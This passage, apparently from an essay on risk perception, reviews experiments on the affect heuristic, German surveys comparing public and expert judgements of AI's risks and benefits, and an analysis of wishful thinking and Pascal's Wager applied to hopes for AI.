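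The evidence is weaker than these figures make it seem, because the same few people produced all 23 correlations. A handful of students with strong likes and dislikes could have shifted many items at once. Finucane and colleagues also used a safer method. They calculated one correlation for each student across the items, leaving out the two most extreme, cigarettes and solar power, and compared the groups. The average correlation was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a marginally significant difference. If time pressure had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the predicted direction about one time in twenty, and in either direction about one time in ten.

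The two groups also spent similar amounts of time thinking, about 4.4 seconds per rating for the hurried students and 5.5 for the others. Of the 26 students who could take as long as they wanted, 22 had a negative correlation between their risk and benefit ratings. The experiment suggests that an extra second of thought may weaken the pattern slightly, but it cannot show what several minutes would do.

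### Changing one rating by writing about the other

The second experiment tested the theory more directly. If people base both ratings on one feeling, then information about risk alone should change what they think of the benefits, because it changes the feeling. Information about benefits alone should likewise change what they think of the risks, which gives four predictions.

| What the text stresses | Effect on the feeling | Predicted effect on the other rating |
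|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Worse | Benefit falls |
| Risk is low | Better | Benefit rises |
| Benefit is high | Better | Risk falls |
| Benefit is low | Worse | Risk rises |

Finucane and colleagues asked 219 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each student received only one of four kinds of text. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described the industry's good safety record and its federal inspectors, but did not mention the benefits of nuclear power. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of the benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

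Many individual students did not react this way. Each student rated three technologies, for a total of 657 cases, and students moved the rating that the text was about in the intended direction in only half of them. In that half, they moved the other rating as predicted 45% of the time, left it unchanged 31% of the time and moved it the opposite way 23% of the time. The shortcut seems to be an average tendency that many individual answers do not follow.

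Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment in a preregistered study with the same texts and 1,552 participants, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. They used a better method of analysis, a mixed-effects model, which is a form of regression that allows for each person giving several ratings. The model also adjusted for participants' ratings of each technology before reading. When a text described only risk or only benefit, participants again changed their rating of the other. That rating was on average 1.15 points lower after a text stressing that the quality it described was high than after one stressing that it was low, with a margin of error of about 0.12.

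Three of the four predictions held. After reading high-risk texts, participants lowered their benefit ratings by 1.01 points on average, and after low-risk texts they raised them by 0.74. After high-benefit texts, they lowered their risk ratings by 0.62. The fourth prediction was that low-benefit texts would raise risk ratings. Participants did rate the benefits considerably lower after reading these texts, but their risk ratings barely changed (−0.14). There was a hint of this in the original experiment, where the only two averages that went against the theory also came from low-benefit texts.

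Efendic and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. A text explaining that natural gas cannot run a refrigerator may be too dull to create much dislike, or people may pay less attention to bad news about benefits than to any news about risks. Participants may also have known that useless technologies are rarely dangerous, as in the invented example, where the only low-benefit technology to survive was safe. If the result carries over to AI, persuading people that chatbots are not much use will not make them more afraid of chatbots.

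Texts about risk also changed people's ratings more than texts about benefit did. By the model's estimate, high-risk texts raised risk ratings by about 2.8 points and lowered benefit ratings by 1.75 points, compared with low-risk texts. High-benefit texts raised benefit ratings by about 2.3 points but lowered risk ratings by only about half a point, compared with low-benefit texts.

### Is a feeling really the cause?

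Neither experiment measured how participants felt about the technologies. Efendic and colleagues say that their replication confirms the effect of the texts but does not show that feelings cause it, and that a more cognitive explanation remains possible.

Finucane and colleagues considered the possibility that people who are asked how risky something is weigh its dangers against its benefits and report how bad it is on balance. A woman who does this may rate nuclear power as less risky after learning that it reduces dependence on imported oil, although she thinks an accident is as likely as before. Her lower rating does not reflect a mistaken belief about accidents, because she is answering a different question from the one she was asked. Efendic and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that "risky" and "beneficial" may mean "bad" and "good" to many people.

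Finucane and colleagues designed the time-pressure experiment to rule out this kind of net judgement. Weighing takes time, so hurried people should do less of it, and the inverse pattern should weaken instead of growing stronger. But a person who decided years ago that nuclear power is not worth the trouble can report that verdict in a second, without weighing anything again. Net judgements would also explain most of the second experiment's results. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people to estimate a quantity, such as how many deaths reactor accidents will cause in the next ten years. If people lower their estimate after reading about oil imports, they are not just reporting a net judgement.

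Participants may also have drawn sensible inferences from the texts. The low-risk text said that the federal government heavily monitors nuclear plants, and a reader might suppose that a government would only go to such trouble for something valuable. The high-benefit text said that nuclear power already supplies a substantial part of the country's electricity, and a reader could reasonably think that a country would not rely so heavily on plants that often failed. These details cast doubt on Finucane and colleagues' assumption that each text was relevant to only one of the two ratings.

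This defence works less well for the high-risk texts, which had the largest effect. If society drops dangerous things that have no benefits, then someone who learns that a widely used technology is dangerous should conclude that it is very useful. Participants instead concluded that it was less useful. They could still argue that accidents and waste are harms, and that a more harmful technology benefits society less overall, but this is again a net judgement.

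Part of the difficulty is that "affect" has more than one meaning. Finucane and colleagues use it both for a feeling such as happiness or sadness and for the goodness or badness that a person associates with a thing. Sjöberg (2006), in *Will the Real Meaning of Affect Please Stand Up?*, argues that affect ought to mean emotion, and that emotion matters little to how people perceive risk. He notes that the correlations other researchers cite are around 0.3, so emotion would account for only about 9% (0.3 squared) of the differences in perceived risk. He thinks the severity of the possible consequences matters much more, and he dislikes the picture of an irrational public that talk of affect encourages. If affect instead means a general sense that something is good or bad, the evidence for it is much better, but it is then hard to distinguish from an overall judgment reached by thinking.

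In *Investigating the operation of the affect heuristic*, Townsend, Spence and Knowles (2013) tested whether the affect heuristic is automatic. They gave 149 people the time-pressured rating task for nuclear power and climate change, along with reaction-time tests of automatic associations. Scores on the rating task were unrelated to results on any of the reaction-time tests. But they correlated with attitudes that participants had reported without time pressure in a questionnaire several days earlier, at 0.35 for nuclear power and 0.44 for climate change. Townsend and colleagues conclude that the affect heuristic may depend more on deliberate thought than psychologists had supposed.

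Their result is suggestive at best. They acknowledge that the reaction-time tests were unreliable, so the tests could hardly correlate with anything. They also scored use of the heuristic as the gap between a person's risk and benefit ratings, regardless of which was higher, so a firm supporter and a firm opponent of nuclear power both received high scores. A test of how much people like nuclear power would place those two at opposite ends, so the two measures could be uncorrelated even if both people relied entirely on feeling.

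Evidence on mood is no clearer. Efendic and colleagues asked their American participants how pleasant they felt and found a slightly stronger inverse pattern among those in a better mood. But an earlier experiment they cite found that a bad mood strengthened the pattern. They also cite a 2021 study in which getting people to recall cases of a danger changed their risk judgements more than changing their feelings did.

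A survey of about 800 people in Germany who take dietary supplements allows a rough check on the idea of a single feeling. *Exploring motivations, information behavior, perceptions, and intentions among dietary supplement users*, the report on the German survey, gives a correlation of −0.31 between the perceived risks and benefits of supplements. General attitude correlated at −0.18 with risk and 0.41 with benefit. If attitude were the only thing linking the two ratings, the correlation between them should equal the product of the other two:

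−0.18 × 0.41 = −0.07

The real figure is about four times as large. Either the attitude questions measured people's feelings poorly, or something other than a general liking for supplements connects the ratings, perhaps beliefs about how well the products work or how strictly the authorities check them.

### Does careful thought weaken the pattern?

If the inverse pattern comes from a quick feeling, people who think more carefully should show less of it. Skagerlund and colleagues found some support for this among 41 university students, who took a short test of cognitive reflection, the ability to notice and reject a tempting wrong answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but actually costs 5. Students who did better on the test had a weaker inverse correlation between their risk and benefit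 ratings, and this held, but only barely, after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

A far larger survey found the opposite. In *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021) asked 3,228 Swedes about the harms and benefits of vaccines, pesticides, food additives and two uses of gene technology. They also measured "need for cognition" (how much a person enjoys thinking) and expected the inverse pattern to be weakest among those who enjoy it most. Instead, in this group, the correlations between harm and benefit to humans ran from −0.39 to −0.60, depending on the technology. Among those who enjoyed thinking least, the correlations were positive, from 0.34 to 0.44. Finucane and colleagues expect harm and benefit to be positively correlated in the world, but here that correlation appeared in the judgments of the people supposedly most prone to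 shortcuts.

It would be surprising if people who dislike thinking had the more accurate picture of pesticides. Some of them may simply have paid little attention to the survey. The need-for-cognition questionnaire has 30 statements, of which 12 express a liking for thinking and 18 a dislike, and each answer counts for 1 to 5 points, in reverse for the 18. A person who ticks "agree" (4 points) every time, without reading, scores

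12 × 4 + 18 × 2 = 84

The low group was everyone below about 87.5, so it would include this person. People who answer this way also tend to choose similar numbers for harm and benefit. Some choose high numbers throughout and others choose numbers nearer the middle, and that alone produces a positive correlation.

Inattention cannot explain the strong inverse pattern among people who enjoy thinking. They may have thought enough about vaccines or pesticides to reach a firm verdict, which then influenced all their answers. That would fit with what Townsend and colleagues suggest, that the pattern is due in good part to deliberate thought. Skagerlund's group tested too few students to outweigh this result. The two studies also measured different things, since a person can enjoy thinking without being good at catching her own mistakes.

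Researchers do not always find the inverse pattern. Efendic and colleagues mention a 2019 study that failed to find it, and Sleboda and Lagerkvist cite three earlier works in which people judged the risks and benefits of technologies to rise together. The kind of risk may matter too. *The impact of risk perception on perceived benefits of generative artificial intelligence*, a study of university students, starts from the hypothesis that people who doubt an AI's accuracy see less benefit in it, and that moderate worry about security can lead people to use it more carefully and benefit more.

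## How people weigh the benefits and risks of AI

People who see more benefit in AI tend to see less risk in it, and a similar pattern holds for nuclear power. This pattern does not show how people combine the two into an overall opinion. Someone who considers AI both very useful and very dangerous could support or oppose it, depending on whether they give more weight to the benefits or the risks.

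Two linked surveys by researchers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany measured how people judge both the benefits and the risks of AI. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence*, questioned 1,100 people whose age, gender, education and region roughly matched those of the German population. The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do or be like in ten years, such as carrying out medical diagnoses, creating many jobs or destroying humanity. Each participant rated 15 randomly drawn scenarios on how likely they were to happen within ten years (expectancy), how risky they were for the participant personally, how useful they were, and how positive or negative the participant would find them if they came true (valence).

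Participants answered one question for each of these, choosing from six possible answers. The researchers converted the answers to −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, so each step is worth 0.4. Zero is neutral on this scale, but nobody could give a neutral answer.

Participants also rated the risk to society, but the researchers dropped this question because the answers correlated at 0.928 with those about personal risk. In the American survey by Eom and colleagues, far more people saw a high risk to society than to themselves. The two findings are compatible because two ratings can rise and fall together even if one is always higher.

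*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) then compared the public's answers with those of 119 academic AI experts who rated scenarios from the same list. The comparison has since appeared in the journal *AI & Society* as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). The table shows each group's average ratings.

| Average rating (−1 to +1) | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
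| Expectancy | 0.127 | 0.252 |
| Risk | 0.347 | 0.193 |
| Benefit | −0.052 | 0.153 |
| Valence | −0.197 | −0.040 |

Experts saw less risk and more benefit, and were less negative overall. The differences were modest. The largest, for benefit, was about half a step on the six-point scale, and even the experts' average valence was slightly below neutral. The two groups largely agreed about which scenarios were better than others, with a correlation of 0.855 between their average valence ratings for the 71 scenarios.

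Brauner and colleagues point out that the absolute levels mean less than the differences, because the levels depend on which scenarios are on the list. A list with fewer scenarios about crime and warfare would have made both groups look more positive.

### Risky and useful at once

The riskier the public found a scenario on average, the less useful they found it, with a correlation of −0.524 across scenarios. The correlation among the experts was −0.534.

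These correlations are poor evidence of bias because some of the scenarios, such as criminals misusing AI, really are both dangerous and useless to almost everyone. The correlation in a list that runs from cocaine to drinking water is poor evidence for the same reason. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of scenarios could have produced spurious patterns.

An earlier version of the public survey, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), lists the average ratings for every scenario. Six of the scenarios show how the ratings vary.

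| In ten years, AI … | Risk | Benefit | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| carries out medical diagnoses | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| decides on medical treatments | 0.46 | 0.06 | −0.15 |
| prevents crimes | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| administers justice in legal matters | 0.65 | −0.26 | −0.43 |
| drives cars independently | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| creates valuable art that people trade for money | −0.11 | −0.38 | −0.16 |

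In the first two scenarios, which concern medicine, participants thought a program that diagnoses patients was useful and only mildly risky, but one that decides on their treatment seemed much riskier and hardly useful at all. Similarly, they saw AI that prevents crime as more useful and less risky than AI that judges criminals. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, reports that the researchers found two main clusters of scenarios. One contained supportive systems, which experts and the public generally approved of, and the other contained autonomous systems that make decisions about matters like politics and war. When Brauner and colleagues asked the public to choose the most important aim for AI governance, 45.3% chose human control and supervision, followed by 13.0% who chose transparency.

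A person could defend these ratings without appealing to feeling. A wrong diagnosis does less harm if a doctor checks it before treating the patient, and a program that also chooses the treatment may add little if the doctor can choose well enough. Giving the program a decision that people could have made themselves then raises the risk and lowers the benefit.

The ratings also show that risk and benefit do not always move in opposite directions. Of the 71 scenarios, the public rated 29 above neutral for both risk and usefulness, and another 39 as risky and not useful. AI-made art and AI with a sense of humour seemed safe but not useful, and only AI as a conversation partner in elderly care seemed both safe and useful. Of the 29 scenarios rated both risky and useful, 14 got a positive valence and 15 a negative one.

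These are averages, so individual participants may not have seen both sides. If half found self-driving cars very useful and fairly safe while the other half found them very risky and fairly useless, the average ratings for both benefit and risk could still be above neutral.

### Differences between people

Comparing people instead of scenarios gives a stronger test, so the researchers averaged each person's ratings over the 15 scenarios they saw. Among the public, the correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.639, meaning that people who found AI riskier also tended to find it less useful. Among the experts, the correlation was weaker, at −0.295.

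The list included crime and warfare, but that cannot explain much of this, since everyone drew from the same list. Luck may explain a little, because someone who happened to draw warfare and surveillance would give high risk ratings and low benefit ratings on average. Most of the correlation must come from differences between people. In their first paper, Brauner and colleagues call the inverse relation a cognitive bias, in which people play down the benefits of whatever they consider risky. Their comparison with experts suggests that people adjust one rating to fit the other because they want to be consistent and find it uncomfortable to think that something is both very good and very bad.

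Both explanations are plausible, but the correlation could arise without either. Someone whose employer replaced him with a program has reason to see more risk and less personal benefit in AI than someone whose AI assistant saves her an hour a day. If both describe their own experience accurately, their ratings of risk and benefit will be negatively correlated.

With only 119 experts, the true correlation among experts could be anywhere from about −0.45 to −0.12, but even the strongest value in this range is well short of the public's. The gap may exist because people who choose to work on AI mostly like it. If general liking for AI is one of the things that links risk and benefit ratings, and experts differ less in how much they like it, their correlation will be weaker even if they reason exactly as everyone else does. This explanation is simpler than the idea that knowledge protects people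 from the shortcut, which also fits less well with another result. When the researchers compared scenarios, the experts' correlation was as strong as the public's.

Even among the public, ratings of AI's risks and benefits are partly separate. A correlation of −0.639 means that differences in one rating account for about 41% of the differences in the other (0.639 squared), compared with about 9% among experts. Members of the public who thought the scenarios more likely to happen also rated AI as both riskier (a correlation of 0.212) and more useful (0.143). If a single good or bad feeling produced both ratings, anything that went with more benefit should have gone with less risk. These correlations are weak, though, and could also arise if some people tend to choose high numbers.

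Older participants saw more risk and less benefit, while people who felt they understood AI and could use it saw less risk and more benefit. But age, gender, comfort with technology and confidence with AI together accounted for only 5.9% of the differences in perceived risk and 9.7% of those in perceived benefit. Knowledge also doesn't always go with lower perceived risk. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues (2024) in which people who knew more about ChatGPT, or had more education, tended to see greater risks.

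According to Brauner and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society* (Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues, 2024) also found an inverse relation between the social risk and the social value that people see in AI. Participants in that study saw medical applications as particularly risky, whereas the Germans rated medical diagnosis as less risky than the average scenario. The difference may come from how each study defined medical AI, since the Germans rated treatment decisions well above average for risk. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, compares results by domain and use, which avoids treating "medical AI" or "AI" as one thing.

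### From two ratings to one opinion

Brauner and colleagues fitted a regression to the public's average ratings of the 71 scenarios to see how perceived risk and benefit combine into an overall judgement. Perceived benefit had a larger weight (0.672) than perceived risk (−0.490). This is an example of risk-benefit asymmetry, in which the two influence the judgement unequally.

The equation also contains a small constant (0.012) and a term for risk multiplied by benefit (0.138), neither of which the researchers could distinguish from zero. For medical diagnosis, with a risk of 0.209 and a benefit of 0.323, it gives

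valence = 0.012 − 0.490 × 0.209 + 0.672 × 0.323 + 0.138 × 0.209 × 0.323 = 0.14

The actual figure was 0.16. Ignoring the two small terms, a scenario's predicted valence is zero when its benefit rating is about 0.73 times its risk rating (0.490 ÷ 0.672). Medical diagnosis is well above this ratio. AI that learns faster than humans has a risk rating of 0.346, so its benefit rating would have to be about 0.25 to reach zero. Its benefit rating was only 0.216, and its valence was slightly negative (−0.036), as this predicts.

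The equation accounts for 96.5% of the differences in valence between scenarios, but this figure is less impressive than it sounds. About 230 people rated each scenario, and averaging their ratings removes most of the individual disagreement. The questions about benefit and valence are also very similar. Answers to the two correlated at 0.904 across scenarios, and someone who has just called a scenario "useful" will rarely call it "negative" a few seconds later.

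For differences between people, the researchers fitted separate equations for the public and the experts:

public: valence = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

experts: valence = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Benefit has about twice the weight of risk for the public (0.703 ÷ 0.361 = 1.95) and about three times the weight for experts (0.623 ÷ 0.195 = 3.19). The equation that predicts valence from benefit and risk accounts for 82% of the differences between people among the public and about 55% among experts. Among the public, benefit ratings alone would account for about 76% (the square of their 0.869 correlation with valence), so including risk adds only about six percentage points.

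It may seem odd that benefit counts for more when the public sees AI mainly as risky and dislikes most of the scenarios. Putting the public's average ratings into their own equation explains it:

−0.036 − 0.361 × 0.347 + 0.703 × (−0.052) = −0.036 − 0.125 − 0.037 = −0.20

The average opinion of AI is negative (−0.20) mainly because most people think AI is risky. Risk contributes −0.125 of that, more than everything else together. Benefit has a larger weight, and people's overall opinions differ mainly because they disagree about how useful AI is. But the average benefit rating is close to neutral, so benefit has little effect on the average opinion.

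### Why experts are less negative

Two things could explain why the experts are less negative than the public. They may see more benefit and less risk, or they may give risk less weight. The equations make it possible to separate these by putting one group's ratings into the other group's equation. With the experts' average ratings, the public's equation gives

−0.036 − 0.361 × 0.193 + 0.703 × 0.153 = 0.00

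The table shows all four combinations.

| | Public's equation | Experts' equation |
|---|---|---|
| Public's average ratings | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Experts' average ratings | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The gap between the public's and the experts' opinions of AI comes almost entirely from differences in the risks and benefits they perceive. If the public saw the same risks and benefits as the experts but still weighed them in its own way, its average opinion would rise from −0.20 to 0.00, slightly above the experts' −0.04. If the public kept its own perceptions but weighed them as the experts do, its opinion would barely change.

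Most of the gap between the experts' and the public's opinions of AI comes from the public seeing less benefit. According to the equation for the public, its opinion would rise by 0.14 (0.703 × 0.205) if it saw as much benefit as the experts do, and by 0.06 (0.361 × 0.154) if it saw as little risk.

Brauner and colleagues put more emphasis on the weights, and present the different trade-offs as a second kind of misalignment between experts and the public. Experts did give risk a lower weight than the public (0.195 versus 0.361) when the researchers compared people. A rough calculation from the published correlations gives the experts' weight a margin of error of about 0.11, so chance alone probably does not explain the difference. But the difference has little practical effect. For someone who rates risk at 0.8 and benefit at 0, the public's equation gives −0.32 and the experts' gives −0.26,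 a gap of less than a fifth of a step on the original scale.

The difference in risk weights also nearly disappears when the researchers compare scenarios instead of people. In that analysis, which leaves out the term for risk multiplied by benefit, the weight of risk is −0.504 for the public and −0.483 for the experts, so both groups rate riskier scenarios lower by about the same amount. The groups differ when the researchers compare people, because an expert who sees more risk in AI than her colleagues do is not much more negative about it.

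The comparison depends on who the experts were. The researchers wrote to about 450 AI researchers, starting with people in their own academic networks, and received 119 usable answers, 77 of them from Germany. Only 57 of the 119 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities, while 51 called themselves well informed and 11 claimed only basic knowledge. Half had worked in the field for five years or less. The answers come from a group of mostly European academics, so they can't show what the people who build the most advanced systems think.

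The experts were also younger, with a median age of 36.5 against 51 for the public, and 93 of them were men. Age matters because older members of the public saw more risk and less benefit. The published test results imply that people's average risk ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of about 0.31. A gap of 14.5 years is about one standard deviation of age, and age correlated with perceived risk at 0.197. So the age gap alone would lead us to expect a difference in risk of

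0.197 × 0.31 = 0.06

The actual difference was 0.154. By the same method, age could account for about 0.06 of the 0.205 difference in perceived benefit. This estimate is rough, partly because younger people also tend to know more about AI, but it suggests that perhaps a third of the apparent effect of expertise may be due to age.

Brauner and colleagues also found that the experts' average ratings varied more from one scenario to another, and take this as a sign of more nuanced judgement. But only about 25 experts rated each scenario, compared with about 230 members of the public. Chance typically shifts an average of 25 such ratings by about 0.12, and an average of 230 by less than 0.04. The experts' averages would therefore vary more even if the two groups judged in the same way.

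### What participants were rating

Some of the public's ratings are strange. On average, participants rated AI that creates many jobs as a greater risk to them personally (0.29) than AI that threatens their professional future (0.15). They rated AI that helps us to have better relationships almost as negatively (valence −0.32) as AI that destroys many jobs. And they rated AI that makes valuable art as less useful (−0.38) than AI that destroys humanity (−0.29).

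Doubt about whether the scenarios would happen explains some of this. A person who thinks AI will never threaten her career has reason to call the risk low, and more than a fifth of participants had retired. But participants thought it even less likely that AI would create many jobs. They may have rated their worries about AI and jobs without paying much attention to whether the sentence described a good or a bad result.

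The rating of better relationships is harder to defend. For the valence question, participants were to suppose that the scenario had come true, and better relationships are good by definition. Those who rated it negatively must have either refused to suppose it or reported how they felt about AI being involved in their relationships at all.

Half of the participants finished the whole survey, including 75 ratings of scenarios and several personality questionnaires, in less than 9.8 minutes. Even if they had spent all that time on the scenarios, they would have averaged less than eight seconds per rating. Brauner and colleagues accept that their method captures quick, heuristic evaluations. They see this as a limitation, but also as informative, because quick feelings influence whether people adopt a technology.

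Asking only one question about each quality makes the problem worse. With several questions about risk, researchers can check whether a participant's answers agree and can average out a misreading of any one question. Averaging over 15 scenarios also reduces the effect of misreadings, but not if participants misread many scenarios in the same way.

People who rely on the affect heuristic may rate the risk, benefit and overall value of AI from a single feeling, rather than judging risk and benefit first and then combining them. A regression on their answers will still produce weights, and benefit may get the larger one only because "useful" is closer in meaning to "positive" than "safe" is. If a survey asked all three questions at once, researchers can't tell from the answers whether people actually weighed risk against benefit.

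What people say about AI may also differ from what they do. In *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025), Brauner said that participants disliked the idea of AI knowing everything about them, yet that many people freely share personal details with chatbots. The two can be consistent, because a person can dislike losing privacy but find a chatbot useful enough to accept the loss.

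The results may not apply to other countries or to the present. Brauner mentions a small comparison in which German and Chinese students differed in how they rated AI and how they weighed its risks against its benefits, though the samples were not representative of either country. Brauner and colleagues also cite a survey by Kelley and colleagues (2021) of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Worry was more common in the United States, Canada and Australia, and excitement in India, Brazil and Nigeria, while South Koreans stood out for stressing AI's usefulness. According to Petrova, the German data date from early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared. Most participants would have had little experience of chatbots then, and opinion of AI has since become more negative in several countries.

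### Would stressing the benefits improve opinion?

Brauner told Dolan that developers and policymakers who want people to accept AI may do better by highlighting tangible benefits than by trying to reduce risks. He called this finding controversial because of real dangers such as data breaches and misinformation.

The surveys' regression weights do not show what causes what. News about a benefit may also change how risky people think AI is, and news about a risk may change how useful they think it is.

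A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the experiment by Efendic and colleagues on nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, each point by which the texts about risk raised the risk rating went with a fall of about 0.63 points in the benefit rating. Each point by which the texts about benefit raised the benefit rating went with a fall of only about 0.22 points in the risk rating. Suppose that the same is true of AI, and that the weights in the German public's equation describe real causes. Good news that raises perceived benefit by 0.2 would then also lower perceived risk by about 0.04, and improve overall opinion by

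0.703 × 0.2 + 0.361 × 0.04 = 0.16

Bad news that raises perceived risk by 0.2 would also lower perceived benefit by about 0.13, and worsen overall opinion by

0.361 × 0.2 + 0.703 × 0.13 = 0.16

News about risk has as much effect as news about benefit, even though people give risk half the weight, because it also changes how useful they think the technology is. If so, a company that advertised its chatbot's benefits but neglected its safety could lose everything the advertising had gained it in one well-publicised accident.

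Both assumptions could be wrong. The people in that experiment had held opinions about nuclear power for decades, and people may react differently to news about a technology they are still getting to know. AI also has many uses, and a person who reads that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice may think less of chatbots without changing her mind about programs that look for tumours.

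## Wishful thinking about AI

People's wishes can also affect what they expect AI to do. Suppose a man whose daughter has an incurable disease reads that AI may soon find cures for thousands of diseases, and he concludes that a cure for hers will probably arrive within ten years. If he would have given lower odds for a disease that nobody in his family has, this is wishful thinking. Wishful thinking, which psychologists also call desirability bias, means believing an outcome is more likely because one wants it. It is an error because wanting something one cannot influence is no evidence that it will happen.

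### From large hopes to low caution

Laakasuo and colleagues argue that AI invites this kind of thinking because it promises so much. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI could grant almost any wish. Their examples include personal teaching in any skill, a society without crime, fantasy worlds of adventure and fame, nearly unlimited energy, and world peace. AI may also speed up the development of other technologies, which makes it relevant even to wishes that have little to do with computers.
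2. Very large rewards make people credulous, even when the chance of getting them is tiny.
3. Attitudes form partly by association, so hearing about one wonderful possibility after another leaves people with a general liking for AI.
4. People who like AI in this general way are less cautious about it.

Laakasuo and colleagues give two reasons why stories about AI disasters may not cancel out stories about AI utopia. People give more weight to evidence that fits their wishes, and good news about a technology's benefits makes it seem safer. Only the first reason can explain a tilt towards optimism, because bad news about a technology's risks also makes it seem less useful.

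The argument also needs a way to tell a wish from a reasonable expectation. Chatbots already teach people languages and programming, so expecting AI to provide personal teaching isn't wishful thinking.

Three psychological claims are easily confused. Wanting an outcome may make it seem more likely, good news may change beliefs more than bad news does, and hope for a future technology may give people an excuse to do nothing now. Any of these could be true without the others. For instance, the father might judge the odds of a cure accurately and still stop looking for other treatments.

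### Pascal's Wager with numbers

Laakasuo and colleagues compare hopes for AI to the Christian promise of heaven, and note that AI already has its first church. They also draw on Pascal's Wager, the argument that it is rational to bet on God's existence, however unlikely it seems, because the possible reward is infinite. By the same reasoning, any action that brings a utopian AI closer is rational, whatever sacrifices it requires and however small its chance of success.

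The reasoning depends on expected gain, which is the chance of a reward multiplied by its value. Suppose an AI project uses up 1,000 units of whatever we value, and an enthusiast and a sceptic disagree about whether it is worthwhile.

| Chance of utopia | Value of utopia | Expected gain | Worth the cost of 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 10,000 | Yes |
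| 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 10 | No |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 billion | 10,000 | Yes |

At first, the sceptic has the stronger argument. The enthusiast then replies that utopia is worth a hundred times more than first assumed, which makes the project look worthwhile. When the sceptic finds evidence that success is a thousand times less likely, the enthusiast raises his estimate of utopia's value a thousandfold. He can always do this if that value has no upper limit, and if it is infinite, the expected gain is infinite at any probability above zero. In either case, evidence about whether the project will work no longer matters.

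An equally large possible loss undoes the argument. Suppose the project could also cause a disaster that is as bad as utopia is good. Call the chance of utopia p, the chance of disaster q, and the size of either one V. The expected gain is then

p × V − q × V = (p − q) × V

If V is 10 billion, a 1 in 1 million chance of utopia and a 2 in 1 million chance of disaster give an expected value of −10,000. Swapping the two chances gives +10,000. A larger V moves the result further from zero but never changes its sign, which depends on whether utopia or disaster is more likely. Deciding which is more likely requires evidence, which the wager was supposed to make unnecessary. If utopia is infinitely good and disaster infinitely bad, the expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

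Infinite rewards are a problem for the wager even if no disaster is possible. A walk in the park also has a tiny chance of leading to utopia, since the walker might meet a brilliant engineer and give her an idea. The walk's expected gain is therefore also infinite, so the wager gives no reason to prefer the AI project.

Laakasuo and colleagues accept that economists may rightly be unconvinced by the wager, though they suggest that people intuitively find something like it persuasive. But wishful thinking changes how probable a person believes an outcome to be, whereas the wager concerns only what to do given that probability. A woman who buys a lottery ticket knowing that her chance of winning is one in ten million may be wasting her money, but she has no false belief about her chances.

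Their example of students who dream of founding a successful company has the same ambiguity. Some students overestimate their chances because they hear about the founders who got rich and rarely about those who failed (survivorship bias). Others may know the odds and think the possible reward justifies the risk. Laakasuo and colleagues add that society may gain when many people attempt something that few achieve, but that it should not make its own decisions this way. If 100 founders each have a 5% chance of success, about five will probably succeed, whereas a society that stakes everything on a single 5% chance will probably lose it all.

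### Does wanting something make it seem likelier?

People tend to expect what they want. Before the US presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Herbert Hoover's expected their own candidate to win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, cite this among many similar findings and explain why none of them proves that wishes cause expectations. What voters know about a candidate could shape both whom they support and whom they expect to win. Some voters may also support a candidate because they already expect that candidate to win.

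Krizan and Windschitl reviewed only experiments in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was, usually by attaching a prize to it, and participants had no control over the result. In the earliest, from 1951, children predicted whether they would draw a picture card from a pack. When one card in ten was a picture card, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point.

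The effect was smaller in adults and depended on what researchers asked. When they asked participants to predict the result of a game of chance, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high if participants wanted it, which would raise the share predicting it from 50% to 69%. When they asked how probable the outcome was or how confident participants felt, desire had practically no effect (0.01 standard deviations across nine samples).

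Wishes tend to affect yes-or-no predictions more than estimates of likelihood, probably because people who have no grounds for either answer pick the one they would like. For example, someone who hopes the next card will be marked may predict that it will be, even though she knows that only half the cards are marked and the chance is 50%. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) call this biased guessing in *The desirability bias in predictions* and found support for it in five experiments. A survey question like "Will AI cure most cancers by 2040, yes or no?" should therefore attract more wishful answers than a question about how likely this is.

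Card games are a poor model for AI because players know the odds. Krizan and Windschitl found only seven experiments on more realistic events, such as contests between other people. In the five with enough data to combine, desire raised probability judgements by an average of 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect, and the results varied widely. In two dart-throwing experiments, the researcher assigned people to teams, and they rated their own team's chance of winning 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In a trivia contest, participants were too optimistic about their teammate in easy categories, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music.

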